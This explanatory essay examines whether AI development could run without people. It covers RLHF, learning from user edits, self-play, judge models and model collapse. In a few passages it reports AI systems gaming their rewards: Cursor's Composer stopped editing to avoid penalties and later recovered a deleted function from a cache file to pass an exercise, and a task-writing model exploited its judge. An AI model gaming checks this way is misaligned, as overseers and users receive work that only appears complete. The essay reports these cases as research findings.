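# Whether AI development can become a closed loop without people, and where human involvement would settle

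## The feedback loop and what it would mean for it to close

An AI model is a program that gets most of its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit a body of examples or score well on practice problems. Companies build models in rounds, and each round starts from what the last one produced, including the last model. For most of the field's history, people did all the work between rounds, but that is changing. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a firm that hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

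In a *feedback loop*, the output of one round is an input to the next. Here, each round produces a better AI system, which is then used to build its successor. The loop would be *closed* if no step needed a person, whether or not people still took part. People disagree about whether it can close, and about how much human work would remain as it got closer.

### One round of development

When a company wants a better coding assistant, someone must first choose a goal, such as a model that can fix bugs in large programs without supervision, and decide what would count as success. Staff then gather text and code that people wrote, worked demonstrations by paid specialists, and practice problems with answers a computer can check. Older models can write some of this material, but people choose the sources and set the rules for filtering them.

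The next stage is training, in which computers adjust the model while engineers write the training code, divide up the computing power and step in when a run crashes. Raters often provide a second round of human judgement here by comparing pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. People then write the tests, read the strange failures and judge whether the results are good enough. Finally, managers decide on the model's release, including who gets it, at what price and with which restrictions.

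After release, customers also contribute data, mostly without meaning to. A programmer who rejects the assistant's suggestion and types a different line has produced a correction. Records of people working with an AI system are called *interaction data*, and they include requests, ratings, edits, corrections and the moments when a person takes over. The developer selects from these records, adds them to the training data and repeats the process.

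Anthropic divides the in-house part of this work into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing the training run) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). It says people still supply the goal in engineering but no longer need to supply the method. It also says that in research Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal. This is a company's description of its own product, though admitting those gaps is against its commercial interest.

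### Two loops that share a model

The cycle just described contains two loops. In the *training loop*, people's use and corrections of a model provide information about what they know and want, which is used to train the next model. In the *research loop*, the model does the work of building its successor.

People could leave one loop and stay in the other. A company might automate every engineer's job and still depend on corrections from millions of users. Or it might train a model entirely on problems that the model generates and a program grades, while human engineers still design the setup. Whether AI development can run without people is therefore two questions, which may have different answers.

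Neither loop requires a single machine that rewrites itself. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a process in which specialised tools speed up coding, data preparation and experiment tracking, people coordinate the tools, and the faster research yields better tools. A loop like this has many channels, and people may be involved in any of them.

### Taking part, being needed, and speeding up

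Three questions about the loop are easy to run together. Do people take part? Are they needed? Does progress accelerate?

We can observe whether people take part by looking at who does the work, but the size of the human share depends on what one counts. Suppose AI systems complete 99 tasks one after another, in a minute each, and a person then spends eight hours checking them all. The human share is 1 per cent of the tasks and about 83 per cent of the elapsed time.

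Whether people are needed depends on what would happen if they left. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost, and notes that people may keep doing automatable work because of regulation or slow adoption. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), quotes finer tests proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A sector reaches *adequacy* when removing every person would no longer stop its output altogether, though the machines would barely keep it going. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. The loop closes at adequacy, which may come long before supremacy, and between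 the two a company could run without its staff but would produce less.

Acceleration is a separate matter. AI has improved quickly while spending on chips and researchers also grew quickly, and progress that depends on such spending can stop when the spending stops. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means growth in AI capability that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes measuring the extent of automation separately from its effects on the pace of progress and on people's ability to oversee it.

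### How far existing systems dispense with people

The research literature offers a rough map. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 in which AI systems take some part in their own improvement. They placed the work on a scale by asking who validates each improvement:

- *Human-in-the-loop*: a person reviews each change, as when a programmer approves an assistant's edits.
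- *Human-on-the-loop*: an automatic signal such as a test suite or a proof checker judges each change, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment.
- *Closed loop*: the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review.

Nearly all the papers fall in the middle category. The closed category has few papers in any area, and the fewest on systems that do AI research. Chen and colleagues concede that their collection is a sample, that one person classified the papers, and that work inside leading companies is included only if the companies publish it. The collection may well be missing the most automated work.

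Their nearest case to full closure is a system called A-Evolve-Training. It handled post-training, the later stage of training that shapes an already capable model for particular uses, for a model with 30 billion adjustable numbers. Over several weeks and four rounds, with no person involved, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, and used the evaluations to decide what to keep. The result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry had 0.87, and placed 8th of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while the outside score did not improve, and it began treating a high internal score as evidence against a candidate.

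It is striking that A-Evolve-Training corrected this unattended, but people had set its objective and the range of changes it could search. The survey's scale takes the objective as given, so it leaves out this contribution. A system can therefore count as closed on that scale and still need a person to choose its goal. Under the stricter definition of closure, which counts choosing the goal as a step, A-Evolve-Training closed one part of the cycle.

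Partial closure of this sort will probably appear first. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, rates AI's independence at each stage on a five-level scale. The ratings run from the second level, where AI follows procedures set by people, to the fourth, where it plans and carries out work within human goals. No stage reaches the fifth, where AI would also choose the research objectives. An average across stages can understate closure too. Anthropic has published automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person in the loop), but only as overall shares of its work, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that such shares can hide a single line of research in which AI leads every task.

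### Why machines that design machines need not explode

Many people infer that closing the loop would accelerate AI development, based on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

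The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in steps in *The Singularity* (2010). People build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves. Because it is better at design than they are, it builds a successor that exceeds it by at least the same proportion. Each successor does the same, and after enough generations the result is far more intelligent than any human. The argument depends on an assumption that Good's definition does not include, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

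Chalmers himself gives a counterexample in which the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, halving each time. Each machine still designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the gains compound to a total of only about 21 per cent, however long the series runs. Good's inference therefore also requires that returns to better designers do not diminish too fast. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of this condition, if outside inputs are fixed, growth accelerates only when a technology that is 1 per cent better raises the pace of new improvements by more than 1 per cent. A shortage of computing power or data could also weaken the loop.

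A 2018 post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, uses computer chess to question the premise. Over more than 30 years, the computing power behind chess programs and the performance of their algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. If designing AI were like that, the rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, *dI/dt = k* log *I*, and intelligence would grow roughly like *t* log *t*, barely faster than a straight line. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion cites similar findings for Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

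The chess evidence for diminishing returns is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how playing strength is measured. A lead of 100 Elo points means that the stronger side should win about 64 per cent of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had made the general point that an argument for an intelligence explosion that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on a logarithmic version of that measure. Chess makes diminishing returns a real possibility, but estimating how strong they are in AI research requires measurements of AI research.

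### Four combinations

Since closure does not bring acceleration with it, and acceleration might come without closure, there are four cases.

| | Progress does not accelerate on its own | Progress accelerates on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **People are still needed** | Semiconductors: engineers use computers to design better chips, but steady progress has taken ever more research effort. | A possible future in Anthropic's essay: AI does most of the development, people choose directions and judge results, and the gains compound. |
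| **No step needs a person** | A laboratory without staff whose successive gains follow Chalmers's series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. | Good's explosion: each machine builds a better one, with returns that do not fade. |

Only the semiconductor case describes an actual industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite it, along with agriculture, as a field where growth has depended on rising research effort. The top right case is the hardest to picture, because a step that does not speed up limits the whole process. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If human review takes a tenth of a project's time and everything else becomes instant, the project runs only ten times faster. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Acceleration could continue for some time with people still in the loop, but only while each hour of human work directs a growing amount of machine work.

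An observer may also find it hard to tell whether the loop is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models improvements that either strengthen or weaken as they pass from one development cycle to the next. In that model, the strengthening can begin before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can occur without any strengthening. The speed of progress by itself is therefore poor evidence of whether the loop sustains itself.

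### The trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

People use this phrase in much of the debate, and it spread across social media after Anthropic's essay, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. It has at least three senses, described in a note from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Some people, including the researcher Andrej Karpathy and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark use it to mean full autonomy, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

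Clark has used the term in more than one way. Cunningham quotes a newsletter in which Clark separates a "maximalist" version, in which AI autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity gains compound. Chen and colleagues say open-ended recursive self-improvement begins when a system changes both itself and the criteria by which it judges improvement.

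Two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because the term has several meanings. In the loosest sense it began long ago, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology in history would qualify. It has not happened in the strictest sense, which is Anthropic's. Lambert's definition concerns acceleration and Anthropic's concerns whether people are needed, so evidence for one gives little support to the other. METR's researchers stopped using the phrase as a technical term for this reason. Discussing feedback, closure and self-sustaining acceleration separately avoids this confusion.

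### Towards zero, or towards a level

A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in *stable equilibrium* because it rolls back after a slight push. A marble balanced on top of an overturned bowl can also stay still, but its equilibrium is unstable because a slight push makes it roll away and not return.

Human involvement in AI development has a stable level if small departures from that level correct themselves. Suppose a laboratory halves the number of people who review its models' code. If the resulting faults cost more than the reviewers' salaries did, the laboratory hires some of them back. If automated reviewers cope instead, and improve with practice, the first cut makes a second one easier and involvement keeps falling. The stable level may be zero. It may also fall year by year as models improve, so a human share that looks steady today may have settled or may still be falling slowly.

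One view is that human involvement will fall towards zero because no part of the work is permanently human. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 there will more likely than not be an AI system that can, when asked, make a better version of itself "completely autonomously". People have already handed over writing code, and then running experiments, to AI systems. Anthropic suggests that research taste, the sense of which problems matter and which results to trust, may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire.

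The rival expectation is that human involvement shrinks and then settles above zero, as the remaining human work becomes scarcer and more valuable. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which presents a system for automated research, argues that full automation lowers quality where decisions need knowledge of the field, that requiring approval of every step loses the time automation saves, and that human expertise is most valuable at a few decision points. One of the system's modes therefore involves people at six points, including when hypotheses are formed and when the experiment's design is reviewed. This is a reason to keep people involved with today's models, but it doesn't establish whether six points will still be the right number for better ones.

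Chen and colleagues give a deeper reason, which is that a loop can have a reliable evaluator and make steady gains while working on a question that is no longer worth answering. Noticing this requires a standpoint outside the loop's own criteria, which a closed loop lacks. The two expectations differ mainly over whether that standpoint has to be human.

Clark's forecast and Anthropic's expectations are partly compatible. Clark's forecast concerns what an AI system will be able to do, which bears on whether people are needed. Anthropic expects that even if AI systems build their own successors, people will move most of their effort into oversight, validation and verification. Human involvement would reach zero only if AI systems could do the work without people and someone also decided to stop checking it.

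## Tracing what people supply to training, and what can replace it

Whether the training loop could run without people depends on what they put into it now. People supply some of this just by using models in the ordinary way, and an afternoon's work can change a model in only a few steps.

### From a working session to a changed model

A programmer who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug may rate its proposed change with a thumbs up or down, rewrite part of it, or stop the assistant and finish the job herself. Software run by the assistant's developer logs her response and converts it into training data. A rating becomes a *reward*, a number such as +1 for a change she liked or −1 for one she didn't. A rewrite becomes a *preference pair*, two answers to the same request with the better one marked. A takeover can become a negative reward for the steps that led her to intervene, or a preference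 pair in which her solution is marked as better than the assistant's. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that earned high rewards or were preferred.

The usual method for learning from pairs is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, without a model answer to copy. RLHF rests on a formula for pairwise choices, the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a score *R* and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

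*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* = *R*(A) − *R*(B)

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88. Suppose the assistant's draft currently scores 2 and the programmer's rewrite scores 1. The formula gives the rewrite a 27 per cent chance of being preferred, but she preferred it. Training shifts the scores to make her choice more probable, by an amount proportional to the probability the formula gave to the draft being preferred, here 0.73. Once the two scores have swapped, that probability is only 0.27 and the same pair shifts them less, so a correction that the model already predicts changes it very little.

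In the classic version, a separate reward model learns these scores, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. A penalty for straying too far from the original model keeps the trained model's language from degenerating. Direct preference optimization, a newer shortcut, uses the pairs to adjust the language model's probabilities without a separate reward model.

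RLHF normally has the model write two answers and a person label the better one, which is extra work. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get preferences from users' edits instead. When a customer-service agent improves a drafted reply, the draft and the edited version form a preference pair without any labelling. The edited reply need not be ideal. If the agent values the draft at 4, the edited reply at 7 and the best possible reply at 10, the edit has closed half of the gap, a fraction Tucker and colleagues call α. They prove an upper bound on how far the model's replies fall short of the best ones on average. The bound is inversely proportional to α, so it is twice as large when edits close a quarter of the gap as when they close half.

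Editors can also write answers that the model would rarely or never have produced, while raters only choose between answers it did produce. Tucker and colleagues tested this approach on film reviews, summaries and a general assistant, using models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters. Learning from edits was faster than ordinary RLHF, even when the edits were weak or noisy. The tests used standard benchmarks rather than a product with customers, and the theory assumes that edits improve the text on average.

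### A coding product that trains on its users

The company behind the code editor Cursor does this with customers. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. That average is 0.15 when the chance is 40 per cent and −0.15 when it is 10 per cent, so in the second case the model earns more by showing nothing. The actual reward is more complicated, since it also allows for the size of a suggestion. The retrained model made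 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

Turning behaviour into a reward involves some crude decisions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this loop that counts pressing the Tab key as accepting a suggestion and ten seconds without pressing it as rejecting it, even if the programmer has only looked away to answer the phone.

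By March 2026 the company was applying the method to Composer, a larger model that carries out whole tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for unexpected damage and releases it. A trial comparing the retrained model with its predecessor found modest gains. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The company uses live users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

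Staff had to fix the conversion into rewards more than once. At first they discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, training pushed Composer towards issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. It edited less and less often until staff noticed and changed the reward formula. This loop therefore relies on users to judge the work and on employees to judge whether the reward still tracks what users want.

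### What a replacement takes away and what it leaves

Developers have four main ways to reduce this dependence on people. Each needs a goal and a *verifier*, meaning anything that distinguishes good output from bad, such as a unit test, a proof checker, a trained judge model or a person.

| Replacement | Human work it removes | Who fixes the goal | The verifier and its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written feedback | Comparing and rating answers | The developer, through written criteria or the choice of judge | A judge model that learned from earlier data |
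| Checkable rewards | Rating answers and writing out solutions | Whoever compiles the problems | An answer key, test suite or proof checker that people wrote |
| Self-play | Supplying problems and examples | Researchers, through the reward formula | Game rules, a program interpreter or a judge model, chosen by researchers |
| AI-built tasks | Writing most of the practice problems | The developer, who decides what kinds of task to build | Often tests that programmers had already written |

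### Feedback from a judge model

Having people label answers is expensive, but a developer can have another model compare the answers instead. Chen and colleagues cite early work in which such judges agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. If a model judges its own answers during training, its errors as a judge coincide with its errors in answering, and training can reward the mistakes it makes most confidently.

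A judge that never changes also limits what training can achieve. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *J-Zero* that once a model's answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect, further training has no signal to learn from. Their system therefore retrains the judge too. A model called the Challenger writes hard tasks, another called the Solver answers them, and the judge scores the answers. After each round, the judge trains on pairs of answers that the researchers rank by how each was produced. They assume the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. They also assume that an answer assembled from smaller sub-questions is better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt.

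This system beat its baselines by an average of 4.2 points on eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and by 8.0 points on three without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines got worse after two. That is good evidence against a fixed ceiling, but "zero data" in the paper's subtitle needs qualifying because the judge began as an existing reward model, which had already learned what good answers look like. The researchers also supplied the rules for ordering the pairs, and those rules don't always hold, since an answer assembled from parts is sometimes worse.

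A model that writes training tasks can also learn to exploit the judge that scores the answers. In *SCOPE* (2026), a fixed judge reads a document, writes a marking scheme for a task based on it and scores the answers. Without filters on the tasks, the task-writing model drifted towards generic questions that earned a good reward but had nothing to do with the document. People no longer marked the answers, but they had to design the filters.

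### Answers that a computer can check

A computer can check some kinds of work without a person judging their quality. A maths problem may have a single correct answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. In training with *checkable rewards*, the model writes its own reasoning and a computer marks only the result, so nobody has to rate answers or write out solutions. People are still needed to make the exercises. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Absolute Zero* that this kind of training still depended on sets of questions and answers that experts had compiled.

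Some checkers are much more reliable than others. Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers first, because they accept no false proof, followed by test suites, which can pass a faulty program, then judge models, and finally a model's own confidence. They observe that systems with more reliable checkers improve themselves more convincingly, but they describe this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. The most reliable checkers also cover the fewest tasks; a proof checker, for example, cannot establish that a report is useful to its reader.

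### Self-play, from board games to code

The strongest precedent for training without human examples comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated a human Go champion in 2016 after learning partly from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *SPADE* (2026) recounts that AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi, also without human data. The rules of Go are enough for this kind of training because they generate endless new positions and determine exactly who won, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. People still supplied the goal and the verifier, since they had written the game's few rules long before.

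Most useful work has no such rules. Zhao and colleagues approached the problem by giving one language model two roles. As the proposer, it writes a small program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it sees two of these three and has to work out the third, by predicting the output, finding an input that would produce it, or reconstructing the program from examples. The interpreter then checks the answer.

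The proposer's reward keeps tasks at a useful difficulty by favoring those that are hard for the solver but possible. The solver attempts each task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is 0. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a task solved in two of eight attempts gives 0.75, and one solved in six of eight gives 0.25.

The trained model, with 7 billion adjustable numbers, averaged 50.4 on a set of coding and maths benchmarks, up from 40.2 before training. The best rival of the same size, trained on 57,000 selected maths problems, averaged 48.6. Larger models gained more, with rises of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion adjustable numbers, which suggests that more capable models need human exercises less. The method still relied on considerable human input. The starting model had already learned from a large body of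 existing text and code, and Zhao and colleagues chose Python, the three types of task and the reward formula. Other systems use different formulas, but researchers still decided what makes a good exercise. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) compares several of these formulas, some of which reward tasks that leave the solver uncertain while others aim for a middling success rate.

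Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They argue that a person with nothing but a Python interpreter could learn every intricacy of Python, but none of the knowledge in real software that does not follow from the language. Similarly, a loop without outside material can only draw out what the model and the interpreter already contain.

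Their own system therefore starts from real software repositories, which hold a project's code and its history. One model plants a bug and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. The same model is then shown which tests it must restore and tries to repair the code. An automatic check rejects defective bugs, such as those where restoring one of the altered files doesn't affect any failing test. The model's success rate rose by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks built from real bug reports, and throughout training it stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written bug descriptions and tests.

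That result suggests that people don't have to write the exercises, at least for repairing software. People still contribute, because programmers wrote the repositories. Wei and colleagues also found that when they simply told the model to insert bugs, it made superficial one-line changes. They got better exercises by telling it to remove larger pieces of code or to undo past changes from the project's history, which is a record of human work.

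### When the exercises stop teaching

Self-play on language tasks has so far been much less stable than self-play in Go. *SPADE* reports that R-Zero, an influential system that uses the majority vote among a model's own answers in place of an answer key, levels off after a few rounds. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a wider pattern of fast early gains followed by collapse, as the proposer, which sets the tasks, drifts towards trivial or impossible ones.

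*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many exercises are wasted in this way. A model made four attempts at each of 63 bugs that a second model had planted. It failed every attempt on 47 of them and succeeded every time on 3. The model was trained by comparing its attempts at the same task, so it could learn only from the 13 tasks, about a fifth, where the results differed. The sample is small, but it shows why a model won't necessarily keep learning just because a computer can generate unlimited exercises.

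To address this, they used a stronger model as a teacher. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 hopeless tasks at least once, and the weaker model could learn from its most reliable solutions. Starting from 101 real software issues, the method raised the weaker model's score on a repair benchmark from 27.7 to 31.7 per cent. Self-play without a teacher reached 29.1 per cent, and the teacher scored 38.5. This kind of method helps a weaker model catch up, but a company that already has the best model has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

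### Practice tasks built at scale

Commercial developers use the same ideas but don't always run a full self-play loop. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model began solving most of its practice problems during training, so the company selected and created harder ones as it went. The company used 25 times as many AI-built tasks as it had for the previous version. To make one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from an existing program while keeping the rest working. The model in training has to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests check the result. Programmers wrote the program and its tests for their own purposes, and a developer can turn that work into many exercises.

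Composer 2.5 also found ways to pass without doing the exercise. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing component. Monitoring software helped the company find these cases. But calling them cheating requires knowing the purpose of the exercise, which the tests do not record.

### Whether corrections use themselves up

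All four replacements reduce the need for human feedback, but interaction data may also become scarce as models improve. People correct a model where it falls short, and as training on those corrections removes the shortcomings, users have less reason to correct it.

Anthropic reports that its Claude models succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The share of sessions without clear success, which offer failures to learn from, therefore fell from 74 per cent to 24 per cent. The company would now need roughly three times as many sessions to collect the same number of failures. If the failure rate kept falling at that pace, the number of sessions would have to double about every three and a half months to keep the supply of failures constant.

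The figures measure corrections only indirectly. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if Claude had clearly done the task "without requiring corrections". The rest include sessions with unclear outcomes, sessions that users abandoned and probably some in which users accepted faulty work, so not all of them involved corrections. The mix of tasks may also have changed over the six months. Anthropic separately reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than a year earlier, even on the hardest tasks. The decline in corrections is therefore fairly well supported, but the factor of three is a rough guide.

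One reply is that people give a better assistant harder tasks, and it fails at those. Developers do this on purpose in artificial training, as with Composer 2.5, and *Explorer-Zero* (2026) describes a task-writing model that has to string together longer sequences of steps as the old ones become easy. Growth in use also helps. Jackson and colleagues mention increases of 10 to 100 times in the volume of text their models process, though they don't say over what period. A threefold rise in sessions seems plausible on that scale.

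Harder tasks replenish the feedback from users and also change it. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents work for hours on their own, users will respond less often but give "crisper" responses, because they will be judging a finished result. That seems right for feedback on whether the work succeeded, but less convincing for feedback on where it went wrong. In its account of Composer 2.5, Cursor acknowledges that a single reward for hundreds of thousands of tokens is a noisy guide to which decision caused the trouble. By contrast, a programmer who rewrites two lines identifies the fault exactly.

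Successful sessions also carry information. Chu and colleagues cite a theorem that the variance of the rewards on a task sets a lower limit on how much a model can expect to improve by training on it. For a reward that is either 1 or 0, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. The variance is 0.19 at the 26 per cent success rate of Anthropic's earlier sessions and 0.18 at the 76 per cent of the later ones, so on this measure the later sessions could be almost as instructive. It falls to 0.05 at 95 per cent and 0.01 at 99. This assumes that every task is equally hard. If Claude always completes 76 per cent of the tasks and never completes the rest, no task has both successes and failures to compare, which is largely what Liang and colleagues found with their planted bugs.

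Interaction data seems to run out at any fixed level of difficulty, and edits will run short sooner than simple verdicts. The supply may continue while people keep bringing harder work and can still tell when the result is wrong, but the human share would still fall. With 740 failures in 3,080 sessions, people have as much to correct as they once had in 1,000 sessions, but they step in on 24 per cent of sessions, down from 74 per cent.

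### What developers still need people to make

Developers still train on material made by people, so the replacements are incomplete. In 2025 Jain described most providers of language models as training on fixed datasets or using paid labellers. In the same year, Wei and colleagues observed that the data for training software agents and the *training environments*, the simulated workplaces where agents practise, both depended heavily on human knowledge or annotation. People also had to inspect the benchmark tasks used to test such agents, because the collected tests and descriptions could be unreliable.

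Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of "skills", documents that tell an AI agent how to carry out a type of task. Skills written by people raised the agents' success rate by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models gave no measurable gain. Agents read these documents while they work and do not train on them, so the result applies to training data only by analogy. It does suggest that experts know things about their work that models could not yet write down usefully for themselves. Several research groups are trying to close this gap, and the figure may become outdated.

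The amount of human material each model needs may nevertheless be falling. Using their 101 starting issues, Liang and colleagues scored 0.6 points higher than a method that used thousands of training problems, although they also had help from a teacher model. In software, then, people's contribution seems to be shifting from large numbers of examples to a smaller stock of realistic environments, reliable tests and difficult starting problems.

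These sources document what developers use but not what they spend on it. Spending could rise even as the number of examples falls, if each remaining example requires a scarcer expert and takes longer to make. Any competent programmer might need only an hour to write a coding exercise that challenges a beginner, but writing one that the best current model can't solve may require a specialist, a working copy of a large software system and several days of checking.

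## Testing whether training stays sound without new human data

A developer could try to do without new human data by training each model on the previous model's output. Researchers have tried this many times since 2023, mostly with small models, and the simplest version fails. The amount of human data needed to prevent the failure ranges from surprisingly little to a great deal, depending on the setting.

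### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one in a thousand human-written documents is about a certain rare disease. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents, which become the next model's only training data. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it. Over many rounds, more rare cases drop out this way, and the output becomes more uniform.

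This decline is called *model collapse*. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases at the edges of the data, known as the tails. In late collapse, its output has much less variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is that a finite sample can miss rare cases by chance, as with the disease. Collapse gets worse if the model is too simple to represent the data, or if training settles on a poor fit.

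The researchers' main experiment used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million adjustable numbers. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, cut the articles into short blocks, had the model write a continuation of each block, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this up to a ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of words that remain plausible to a model at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. Training on model-written text alone raised it again by 20 to 28 points, but when each round included a random 10 per cent of the original articles, performance got only slightly worse. In one example, the researchers gave the models a passage about medieval church towers, and the ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits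 with tails of various colours.

Repetition of this kind is a common fault in language models, so Shumailov and colleagues checked whether it was causing the collapse. When they penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled from the original runs. So collapse is real, but discarding all human data after the first round is an extreme case.

### A bell curve refitted for a hundred rounds

The mechanism is easier to see with a bell curve, which has only two numbers to learn, the mean (its centre) and the variance (a measure of its width). In this example, the human data follow a curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In each round, the "model" is a new curve fitted to *n* = 100 points, of which a fraction *f* are fresh human data and the rest are drawn from the previous round's curve.

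Let *v* be the model's expected variance, meaning the average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. Let *M* be the expected square of its mean, which measures how far the centre has strayed from 0. If *w* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*v*, then:

next *v* = (1 − 1/*n*)*w* + *f*(1 − *f*)*M*

next *M* = (1 − *f*)²*M* + *w*/*n*

The factor 1 − 1/*n* is there because 100 points spread slightly less around their own mean than around the true mean. The term *f*(1 − *f*)*M* is the extra spread from mixing two sources with different means, and *w*/*n* is the chance error in the new mean.

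With no human data, the first equation becomes next *v* = 0.99*v*, and after 100 rounds the variance is down to 37 per cent. The true curve produces a point more than 2 units from its centre about once in 22 tries, while a curve with 37 per cent of the variance does so about once in 1,000.

| Human points in each 100 | Variance after 100 rounds | Level at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
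| 1 | 68% | 66% |
| 5 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% |

One human data point in every hundred is enough to stop the decline. Without human data, nothing would widen the curve again if chance made it too narrow in one round. The human points gradually do this, so its width settles at a stable equilibrium.

For small *f*, the variance settles close to 2*nf*/(1 + 2*nf*), where *nf* is the number of human points per round. One human point per round therefore keeps the variance at about two-thirds whether the model contributes 99 points or 9,999, although recovery from an accident takes far longer with 9,999. So in this example, the human share of the data can keep falling without harm as long as the amount of human data stays the same.

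The curve still settles without fully matching the truth. Here *v* and *M* always add to 1, so the error in the curve's centre grows as the curve narrows. With one human point per round, the centre is typically off by about 0.58.

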